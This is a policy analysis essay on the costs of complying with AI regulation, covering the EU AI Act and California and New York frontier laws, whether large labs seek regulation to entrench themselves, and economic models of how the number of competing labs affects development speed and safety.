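People arguing about the AI Act often cite two figures: compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, and it could add up to 17 percent to development costs. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) repeat both in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, trace the 17 percent to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank that had helped the Commission estimate the costs of its first draft.

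The researchers got the 17 percent by pricing five groups of requirements: data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Together these came to about €29,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to build. The figure is an upper limit that assumes the company did none of this work already. A medical device maker that already tests and documents its software would pay less.

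The €400,000 appears to be the sum of the high estimate for setting up a quality management system, about €330,000, and about €71,000 for a year's upkeep. A company needs only one such system, however many products it sells. A company with ten products could therefore spread the cost over all of them, at about €40,000 each, while a startup with one product would have to recover the full amount from that product. So this figure supports the critics' point about fixed costs better than the 17 percent does.

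Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson criticized the early estimates in 2021. Both numbers are a poor guide to costs for AI companies in general, and neither measures what Anthropic or Mistral spends on a frontier model. They cover high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be between 5 and 15 percent of AI applications. They are also based on a draft that lawmakers later changed, written before chatbots were a mass product and before the act had rules for general-purpose models.

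The 17 percent figure has nevertheless been used in the US debate. An opinion article in Fortune that argues for replacing state AI laws with national standards mentions "approximately 17 percent overhead" and attributes it to industry estimates. This seems to be the same European figure, used here in an argument about California and Colorado.

The article's main example is PerceptIn, an autonomous driving startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 per deployment, over twice what it spent on research and development. It later went out of business. The article also cites Harvard researchers who described a "compliance trap," in which regulatory costs use up a startup's money faster than it can earn revenue.

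That phrase, and apparently the PerceptIn figures, come from a 2023 paper by Weiyue Wu and Shaoshan Liu. Liu founded PerceptIn, so he knew its finances but was not neutral. If the figures date from 2023, they can't reflect the 145 state AI laws blamed in the article for today's burden, since states passed those laws in 2025. PerceptIn also put vehicles on roads, where regulators were demanding safety evidence long before anybody proposed a frontier AI law. Its experience is a warning to robotics startups but very weak evidence about SB 53, which would not have applied to it.

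The researchers' general result also depends on a strong assumption. They found that a 200 percent increase in fixed compliance costs would cut a startup's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. Tripling those costs would take away 20 percent of revenue only if the startup was already spending 10 percent of its revenue on compliance. Trebbi and colleagues' payroll study found that compliance accounts for 1.34 percent of the average American firm's wage bill. One figure is a share of revenue and the other a share of wages, but the gap is too wide for the startup in the example to be typical.

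### Compared with the cost of training a model

In 2023, training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). The table compares that with a hypothetical startup that has raised $3 million in a seed round, its first serious funding round. It converts euros at $1.15 each.

| Cost | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of a $3 million seed round |
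|---|---|---|
| California privacy and security rules, $16,000 a year | 0.02 percent | 0.5 percent |
| PerceptIn, $344,000 per deployment | 0.3 percent | 11 percent |
| EU quality management system, €400,000 in the first year | 0.5 percent | 15 percent |

The $16,000 is the Fortune article's figure for a small business. No single company would face all three costs, and a seed-stage startup would face the largest only if it made a high-risk product. For such a startup, 15 percent of its money could equal the salaries of two or three engineers.

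The leading models now cost far more to train. If Sacks is right, they use about a hundred times 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 10²⁷. Even if the price of computing has halved since 2023, a run of that size would cost about $500 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A lab that spent $10 million a year on compliance would add 2 percent to the cost of one training run.

Computing costs already keep nearly everyone from building frontier models. A university group or ten-person startup that can't afford the chips loses nothing when a legislature requires audits of companies that can. Critics of the rules could answer that high computing costs don't justify adding regulatory costs, and that a few companies, such as Mistral, are close enough to the frontier for a modest extra cost to matter.

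Application startups, by contrast, can rent a frontier model for a few dollars and build a product in weeks, so computing costs keep few of them out. If the product screens job applicants, compliance may well be their largest fixed cost. The burden of AI rules relative to other entry costs is therefore probably greatest among application startups, which frontier laws barely affect.

### How thresholds go wrong

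Many French labor laws start to apply at 50 employees, and an unusually large number of firms have 49. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages are slow to fall and 1.3 percent if wages adjust freely.

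The economists also found that workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat, while small firms gained because they escaped the cost and faced weaker competition from firms that had to pay it. A size threshold can therefore harm the economy without entrenching the largest companies.

Labs seem unlikely to bunch just below California's $500 million revenue line the way French firms bunch below size thresholds. Suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and a lab keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales. It would need $25 million in extra sales to cover the cost, so it might prefer $499 million in revenue to $510 million. But a lab whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in a few weeks, and no sensible investor would want it to stop growing. Bunching is more likely at the EU's €150 million line for small mid-caps, since many of the firms near it make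 ordinary software or machinery and grow slowly.

Computing thresholds are easier to dodge, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. It could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and lose very little quality. It could also train a smaller model that does more computing each time it answers a question. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that reasoning models, which work this way, have complicated the link between training compute and capability.

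Companies can also change how the law classifies their products. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. They suggest that a firm might add a human who nominally reviews an AI system's decisions, then argue that the system no longer meets the AI Act's definition. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that didn't legally count as modified. Yew and colleagues concede that there is little documentation so far of companies doing this under the AI Act. If companies do, large firms with good lawyers will presumably be better at it.

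#### Fixed lines in a growing industry

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Only a handful exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The number of developers will grow more slowly because each large lab trains many models.

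If the price of computing halved every two years, the training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $9 million in 2030. A fairly ordinary company could then cross the computing threshold. Under SB 53, it would only have to publish the short report and meet the other light duties, unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. SB 1047 would have exempted such a company altogether, because it also set a spending threshold, which would have risen with inflation.

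Critics of SB 1047 worried that a threshold nobody could update might come to capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

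#### Duties that arrive by contract

Customers can still demand work that a statute exempts a company from doing. A bank that must show its lending software is accurate will want test results from the startup that supplied it, even if the startup has no duty to regulators. The AI Act already requires makers of high-risk systems and many of their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The July changes made these contracts more explicit, according to DLA Piper.

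A startup with ten large customers might therefore have to fill in ten different questionnaires, each with its own definition of bias. Nobody seems to have measured how much this costs in AI. It could easily exceed the cost of dealing with one regulator, and raising the statutory threshold would not reduce it.

#### Fifty sets of rules

The Fortune article gives the example of a hiring tool that must meet California's record-keeping and bias-testing rules, Colorado's impact assessments and New York City's independent bias audits. Each law adds a fixed cost, and the laws define basic terms differently. If complying with each state's rules cost a startup $16,000 a year, the total for fifty states would be $800,000 with no overlap in the work, but it might be little more than $16,000 if the states accepted one another's paperwork.

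The frontier laws are closer to the second case. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a coherent compliance regime with shared definitions and core obligations. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

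Congress could replace the patchwork of state laws with a single law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft in June 2026 that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption would save small companies money, but if the national rules were too weak, states could not add stronger ones until the three years ended.

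### Whether AI can do the compliance work

AI may make compliance much cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how much to regulate, expect future AI systems to test other models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports, track changes in the law and correspond with regulators.

They also list work that AI can't make much cheaper. Guarding a data center requires people on site, and some safety tests need humans to try to misuse the model. If a law required a lab to wait six months before distributing its weights, software couldn't shorten the wait.

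If AI made compliance cheaper for every firm by the same proportion, the gap between their costs as shares of revenue would shrink, but the ratio would not. The $2 million audit cost the hypothetical startup half its revenue and the lab 0.01 percent. If AI cut the price to $200,000 for both, the startup would pay 5 percent and the lab 0.001 percent. The startup's burden would still be 5,000 times the lab's, but it would be survivable, which a 50 percent burden usually isn't. For the decision to enter a market, the share of its own revenue a firm must pay matters more than the ratio.

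Automating compliance might not help startups much. The leading labs have the best models, so they may automate their own compliance first, or sell the tools to smaller rivals at a high price. Regulators could also respond to lower compliance costs by adding requirements. And a startup would still be responsible for mistakes its compliance software made.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger" to address the problem of timing. A legislature would pass a rule that took effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work. Their example is a ban on unauthorized exports of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Human experts currently have to run most of the tests for this, which a small firm may be unable to afford. The ban would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed with false positive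 and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each and a price of no more than $10,000 per model. The seller would have to offer the test to every regulated firm on fair terms.

Compute and revenue thresholds are meant to ensure that only rich companies pay to comply. A trigger that delays a rule until there is a cheap automated test for compliance would instead hold down the cost for everyone and give developers a reason to build the test. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous capability might arrive before the test, and so before the rule takes effect, which could be disastrous if the rule is about pathogens. They also warn that someone could use an accurate automated test to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

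Marino and Lane go further and argue that AI systems are becoming too complex and change too quickly for human compliance teams to keep up. They sketch a program with an "Inspector" that continuously checks a system against the law and a "Mechanic" that repairs whatever fails, for instance by filtering bad training data. They expect this to lower barriers to entry. But the program is only a proposal, and it depends on verifying information from outside suppliers without seeing the underlying data, which they describe as an open problem. This would be especially hard for a startup that builds on a closed lab's model and can't inspect it.

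### Other ways to help small developers

A safe harbor protects a company from some legal consequences if it follows an approved procedure. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest versions of varying strength, from fewer inspections to a rule that using an approved compliance system proves reasonable care and rules out a negligence suit. The strongest version would give a startup legal certainty and might help it get insurance. But people hurt by a flaw the system missed would have no negligence claim, and the startup would have little reason to look for dangers the system doesn't cover.

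California has chosen a weaker version. As Moses describes it, SB 813 lets companies volunteer for an audit by a government-credentialed organization, and the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" their liability in a later lawsuit. Victims lose less this way, but a startup gets less legal protection for what it spends on the audit. A company that can't afford the audit might even look careless next to a rival that paid for one.

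Shared audits would let startups split the fixed cost. If ten startups build on the same model, an auditor could examine it once for $2 million and charge each of them $200,000, and each startup would then test only its own changes. The saving is large, but so is the risk, because a flaw the auditor missed would remain in all ten products. Some dangers also appear only when a startup connects the model to something new, such as a payment system, so the startup's own tests would still need to be thorough.

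Computing usually costs developers more than compliance does, and public computing would help with that cost. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud for research and "equitable innovation," but that part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to subsidies for firms that work with large models, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). That is about $14 million, enough to help many startups adapt existing models but far too little to train a frontier model.

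Qian and colleagues modeled a market in which two startups pay to fine-tune one lab's AI model and then compete for customers. Compute subsidies made consumers better off only when computing and data preparation costs were already fairly low. Policies that pushed the startups to compete on quality, such as a disclosure rule that bans misleading claims about what an AI product can do, always benefited consumers but raised the lab's profits and lowered the startups'.

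Subsidized computing doesn't weaken any safety duty, but it could give more developers capable models, and any of them might make a mistake. A government could require safety tests in return for the subsidy, though that would bring back some of the compliance work.

Fees that rise with revenue are the easiest remedy to defend on safety grounds, because the regulator gets the same budget whoever pays. New York will charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running its AI office, a provision California lacks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The statute doesn't specify what the shares will be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion. If one of them has $600 million in revenue, it would pay $2 million under equal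 shares but $60,000 under shares based on revenue.

But the fee covers only the state's costs, and a developer's own testing will probably cost more. O'Keefe and Frazier mention subsidizing small labs' use of automated tests, which a state could fund with a slightly higher fee on the largest developers. Small labs would then run the same dangerous-capability tests as everyone else, so the public would lose much less protection than under an exemption.

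## When large labs gain from costly rules, and whether they seek them

A costly rule can drive a small firm out of business without making any large one richer. Even if a large lab profits from a rule, that doesn't show the lab asked for it. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture combines a claim about effects with a claim about motives, and the two claims need different evidence.

### When an incumbent comes out ahead

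An incumbent gains from a costly rule only if the extra profit it earns when rivals leave exceeds its own cost of complying. Suppose the invented market from earlier, where customers spend $900 million a year, now has two incumbents and two entrants, each earning about $56 million. A new rule costs each incumbent $20 million a year and each entrant $60 million, perhaps because the incumbents already have safety teams. The entrants can't cover that cost, so they leave. The price rises 50 percent, and each incumbent, with twice the sales at twice the margin, earns $225 million, or $205 million after complying.

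This is the outcome critics fear, but it depends on the details.

| Invented case | Firms that remain | Each incumbent earns |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | $56 million |
| Incumbents pay $20 million, entrants $60 million, and both entrants leave | 2 | $205 million |
| Same costs, but one entrant stays | 3 | $80 million |
| All four pay $20 million | 4 | $36 million |
| Only the incumbents pay $20 million | 4 | $36 million |
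| Every firm pays $20 million and anyone can enter | 6 | $5 million |

If one entrant left, the other might well stay, because three firms would earn $100 million each and it could then afford the $60 million. The incumbents would still gain, but much less than if both left.

If every firm pays the same $20 million and nothing else keeps newcomers out, the gain disappears. Even if both entrants left, profits of $205 million would attract a third firm, and more would enter until a seventh couldn't cover the $20 million. This describes application startups better than frontier labs, which are much harder to replace.

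Economists call the incumbents' tactic raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a dominant firm can profit from it even if no competitor closes. Rivals with higher costs sell less, so the dominant firm can immediately raise its price or take some of their customers. If it instead cut prices to drive them out, it would lose money now in the hope of earning it back later.

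The tactic pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, and a 1 percent price increase makes customers buy 1 percent less and rivals supply 2 percent more. If a rule adds a dollar to rivals' cost of producing one more unit, Salop and Scheffman's formula implies that the dominant firm can charge 50 cents more without losing sales. It gains if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own cost per unit.

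That calculation covers costs that grow with output, which were the focus of the older theory, according to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A fixed cost such as an audit fee shouldn't affect prices until a firm leaves the market or decides not to enter.

Salop and Scheffman mention that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the leader almost nothing. California's SB 1047 might have had a little of this effect. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the safety plans the bill demanded resembled ones that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and that some other companies had no such plans. Those three labs would have paid relatively little to comply, while others would have had to catch up. But because of the bill's spending threshold, those others were mostly large companies too.

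SB 53 is closer to the case in which only the incumbents pay, because its revenue test spares startups the heavier duties.

### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry generally acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. The usual view at the time, 1971, was that governments regulate industries to protect the public. One of his examples was the import quotas that American oil companies had obtained, which cost the public $5 billion a year. He reasoned that the companies had not sought cash instead because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, while a limit on entry keeps the benefit among existing firms.

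Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He also cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

Under Stigler's theory, small firms can win too. He noticed that they have more influence in politics than in the market, and that regulators tend to favor them when handing out benefits. For example, the smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent. The exemptions for small developers in recent AI laws fit this part of his theory quite well.

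Stigler overclaimed, according to a critique in ProMarket. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a softer version of Stigler's claim, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes: a rule can improve health or safety and still hurt small competitors. This can happen without anyone planning it. Peltzman's examples are the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which he says led many smaller banks to exit.

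People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler, but his article never used it, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The phrase can describe a law that an industry shapes from the start, or a regulator that gradually comes to see things the industry's way. AI regulators may be especially prone to the gradual kind, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the labs.

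### Altman's request for a license

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He also wanted the government to set safety tests and require independent audits. Of the rules the labs have requested, a license comes closest to Stigler's control of entry, because an agency can refuse to grant one.

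But Altman also told the senators not to slow down startups, researchers or open-source projects. He suggested a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, on what a model can do. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) likewise limits the proposal to models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities." Asked about the dangers of a new agency, he said it could impose a burden that a company like his could handle and a smaller one couldn't. Gary Marcus, a professor testifying beside him, agreed and added the danger of regulatory capture, in which heavy requirements keep out smaller companies without making AI much safer.

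The exemption only partly addresses the suspicion, because a startup that outgrew the threshold would need a license just as it was becoming a threat to OpenAI.

By May 2025 Altman had changed his emphasis, telling the Senate that he wanted sensible regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI had been counting on a license to keep competitors out, it is odd that it stopped pressing for one when it had more competitors than in 2023. But it may have decided that a Congress and president hostile to regulation would never agree.

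### Who fought SB 1047

In 2024, most of the large labs objected to SB 1047, a costly AI safety bill in California. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that frontier models were a federal matter and that the bill could push engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision in its letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, ThePrint reported.

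Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted in 2018 that a company as large as his has the resources to follow more rules, while a small new one might struggle, as Reason recalled in June 2026. Meta still opposed the bill. One likely reason is the bill's treatment of modified copies, which mattered to Meta because it released Llama's weights. A rule that burdens one business model more than others can easily hurt a large company that relies on that model.

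Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill. It asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it wasn't certain. It said companies like itself could feasibly comply and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. It still objected to the state's power to act before any harm occurred, identity checks on cloud customers, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections it thought people could abuse.

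Anthropic had obvious reasons of its own to want these changes, but they would have made the bill cheaper to comply with for every company it covered. A lab trying to raise its rivals' costs would presumably have kept the expensive requirements.

Investors lobbied harder against SB 1047 than any lab lobbied for it. a16z (2024), which disclosed investments in nearly 100 AI developers, warned that the bill would increase concentration because large software companies have many lawyers of their own, while startups have to hire expensive outside ones. In an interview a16z published on its website while the bill was pending, the investor Anjney Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and a regressive tax on innovation. Y Combinator wrote a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. In a coalition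 letter, the R Street Institute argued that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier.

To show that the $100 million threshold would catch startups, a16z pointed out that many had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and few startups spend everything they have raised on one training run. The firm made a stronger objection when it said that a new state division would have almost unlimited discretion to change the thresholds. Legislators eliminated that division about two weeks later.

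After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) described a16z's campaign against the bill as a "winning crusade." The bill would have been an unusual attempt at regulatory capture, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all raised objections and Anthropic was only cautiously in favor.

### From state laws to federal rules

The labs were friendlier to the lighter laws that followed. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers satisfy state requirements by following federal or European safety agreements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next month. In New York, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized an early version of the RAISE Act, partly because he thought its fines could threaten smaller companies. Both labs spoke well of the act after the governor signed it, while asking for a national law.

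Leaders of the large labs disagreed more sharply about federal preemption. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz both backed a political fund whose first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the State Assembly. That put a frontier lab's president on the same side of the RAISE Act as investors who claim to speak for "little tech."

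By June 2026, frontier labs wanted formal federal rules, partly because they were instead subject to ad hoc oversight by the Trump administration. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives considered this oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. A predictable law might be an improvement for such a company even if it kept out no competitors.

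In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership. The two labs and Google were also reportedly planning an industry standards body (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, said the calls for safety looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" labs write the standards for everyone.

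Gomez also has a business to protect. But a standards body run by three leading labs deserves more suspicion than those labs' support for a bill, because its members could write standards that match what they already do, and no legislator would have to vote for them.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and other explanations

Bruce Yandle once reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government and expected businesses to welcome his efforts to make them cheaper, but some companies were afraid he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when bars are closed. He thought the most successful alliances of this kind form around a real public concern.

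SB 1047 had clear "Baptists", Yandle's term for people who support a rule on principle. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it had no licensing regime. Its "bootleggers", who support a rule because they profit from it, are harder to find, because most of the labs that should have profited opposed the bill. The opponents look at least as much like Yandle's alliance as the supporters do, since academics and open-source advocates who objected on principle worked alongside investors with a financial stake.

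Sincere concern probably explains part of Anthropic's record. In 2024 it wrote that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew which safety practices worked. Its 2026 requests for stricter federal rules roughly fit that schedule. This counts against the idea that it began supporting regulation only after becoming a market leader. But a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still favor a solution partly because it helps its business.

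OpenAI's statements are consistent with a simpler motive, wanting uniform rules. It asked for a federal agency in 2023, opposed a state bill in 2024 because it wanted federal rules, and wanted common standards in 2026. A single set of rules saves a large lab money, and it would also help the founders at the Axios roundtable. But Congress hadn't passed any such law, and leaving regulation to Congress when it doesn't act can mean having no rule at all. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that it preferred federal action in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time.

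Labs may also want a rule because it binds their competitors. A lab that spends two extra months testing a model risks being overtaken, unless every lab has to do the same. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who has modeled this kind of race with two other researchers, said that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This gives labs both a selfish reason and a safety reason to support a rule, even if it drives no competitor out of the market.

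### What would tell the motives apart

The size threshold a lab asks for helps show why it wants the rule. A lab that mainly fears a race needs the rule to bind the other leaders and has little reason to care about companies far behind, while a lab that wants to keep challengers out needs a threshold low enough to catch them. Altman's and Anthropic's support for exempting small developers therefore counts somewhat against the capture theory, and Sacks's complaint that a proposed threshold is about a hundred times below the leading models counts somewhat in its favor. A low threshold isn't conclusive evidence of capture, since a lab could also want one because it thinks models a year or two behind the frontier are already dangerous.

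The kinds of cost a lab accepts also matter. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that can spend money on visible compliance or on reducing harm. The vendor makes its product just transparent enough to satisfy buyers' requirements, and reduces harm only as far as the likely penalties make worthwhile. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 37 percent when customers are locked in and no outsider has audit rights. With independent audits and easier switching, it falls to zero. Penalties for the harm itself also make the vendor more careful, even when regulators can't see what it is doing.

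A purely self-interested lab would like paperwork and resist outside audits and liability. The labs have been fairly supportive of audits. Altman requested independent ones in 2023, and Amodei wants evaluators inside the labs. Their record on liability is mixed. Anthropic's 2024 letter listed stronger liability for catastrophes as one way to make safety plans effective, but Amodei now prefers to keep the ordinary standard of reasonable care. OpenAI supported Illinois's proposed liability shield for frontier developers. Since large labs have more to lose in court than startups do, their opposition to liability looks more like ordinary cost-cutting than a plan to exclude competitors.

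Private documents would be better evidence than any of this. A memo estimating how many competitors a license would eliminate would be strong evidence that a lab sought rules to entrench itself, as would an amendment it privately proposed that raised costs only for smaller companies. A long record of asking for rules that hurt the lab's own position would suggest otherwise. Public letters can't settle the question, because sincere and cynical labs would both write about safety.

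### Why a bad motive doesn't make a bad rule

Seat belt makers profit when the law requires seat belts, and the belts still save lives. Similarly, an independent test that would catch a model that could help someone build a bioweapon is worth having even if the lab that lobbied for it wanted to hurt a competitor. To argue against the test, a critic has to show that it doesn't work, that it costs too much, or that a cheaper rule would work as well.

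Knowing a lobbyist's motive still helps legislators decide which parts of a bill to check. If a leading lab wrote the first draft, they should examine who sits on the standards committee, whether a new company can appeal a refusal, and whether the required tests match the ones that lab already runs. They can change any of these without giving up the safety goal.

A lab that sincerely fears bioweapons could still propose a rule that only three companies in the world could afford to follow.

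## Whether fewer competing labs develop AI more slowly

Most economic models of the race imply that if a rule left only three companies at the frontier, they would hurry less than ten would. But the size of the effect varies a lot between models, and one model reverses it. Nearly all the models also count only rivals with a real chance of winning, whereas costly rules mostly threaten companies that are already behind.

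The models also differ in whether they measure when a technology arrives or how likely it is to cause a disaster. A technology can arrive sooner because more people are looking for it, even if nobody skimps on safety.

### Patent races

The oldest models concern patents, where whoever makes an invention first takes the whole reward. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed n identical firms that each make a single payment, x, at the start. The payment buys a discovery rate h(x), which is the chance per year that the firm succeeds. If the firm's rivals have a combined rate of a, the interest rate is r, and the invention earns V a year, the firm's expected profit is:

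V·h(x) / [r·(a + r + h(x))] − x

Each extra rival lowers a firm's chance of getting its money back, so each firm spends less. But Loury showed that the first discovery still comes sooner when more firms are searching, provided that they don't overreact to one another's spending.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed how the firms pay. Apart from a fixed sum F at the start, a firm now pays x a year until somebody makes the discovery. If V stands for the total value of the prize, the expected profit becomes:

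(V·h(x) − x) / (a + r + h(x)) − F

An extra rival now shortens the time a firm expects to keep paying for research. That makes faster research cheaper, so each firm spends more and the discovery again comes sooner.

Suppose a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its discovery rate, and the interest rate is zero. With a prize worth $800 million, two firms in Loury's model would spend $100 million each, and four firms would spend $75 million each. The four would still make the discovery in 42 percent less time on average. In Lee and Wilde's version, going from two firms to four would raise each firm's yearly spending by 65 percent and cut the average time to discovery by 61 percent.

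AI labs have both upfront and ongoing costs, since they buy data centers in advance and pay researchers every month. The two models therefore leave it unclear whether a lab would spend more or less after losing a rival, but in both, the industry as a whole would develop the technology later. Much of this delay comes simply from having fewer firms working on the problem. If each firm's spending stayed the same, two firms would take twice as long as four.

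Neither model includes danger or experience. As Doraszelski (2003) points out, what a firm has learned from past research makes no difference to its current effort in models of this kind, so a firm with ten years of work behind it is no closer to the discovery than one that has just started. Since no firm can pull ahead, calling the contest a race is a bit misleading. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) let firms build up a lead and found that a follower gives up unless it can jump ahead of the leader, even when its chance of winning is almost as good.

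The effect of competition on research also depends on whether the winner keeps the whole reward. Reinganum found that more rivals raise research effort when a patent protects the winner perfectly, but may lower it when imitators share the reward. Imitators can share the reward in AI, because labs have no perfect patent on a better model.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race that teams can win by skimping on safety. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is that team's safety level. Capability decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by lowering s when μ is small.

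A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for that team as a disaster.

In the simplest case, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

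s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if μ is at least e·n. When μ and e both equal 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

The results change when teams know more. The table applies the paper's formulas to two settings, one where cutting corners helps a lot and teams are hostile, and one where skill matters more and teams are friendlier.

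| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1: two teams | Five teams | μ = 4, e = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams makes a disaster slightly less likely in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then have no need to gamble, so only weak ones do, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of a smaller group.

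If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind. Extra teams tend to narrow that gap, so they raise the risk. This case is probably the closest match to today's labs, which can test one another's models the day they are released but can't see what a rival hasn't released.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. But their model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to predict whether fewer teams would take longer to develop AI. It also draws every team's capability from the same range, which makes every team equally likely to win. A company that a $2 million audit would put out of business is not as likely to win as a large lab.

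### A fixed pool of chips and researchers

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of competing firms affects both speed and safety when each firm divides scarce resources between the two. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. Safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

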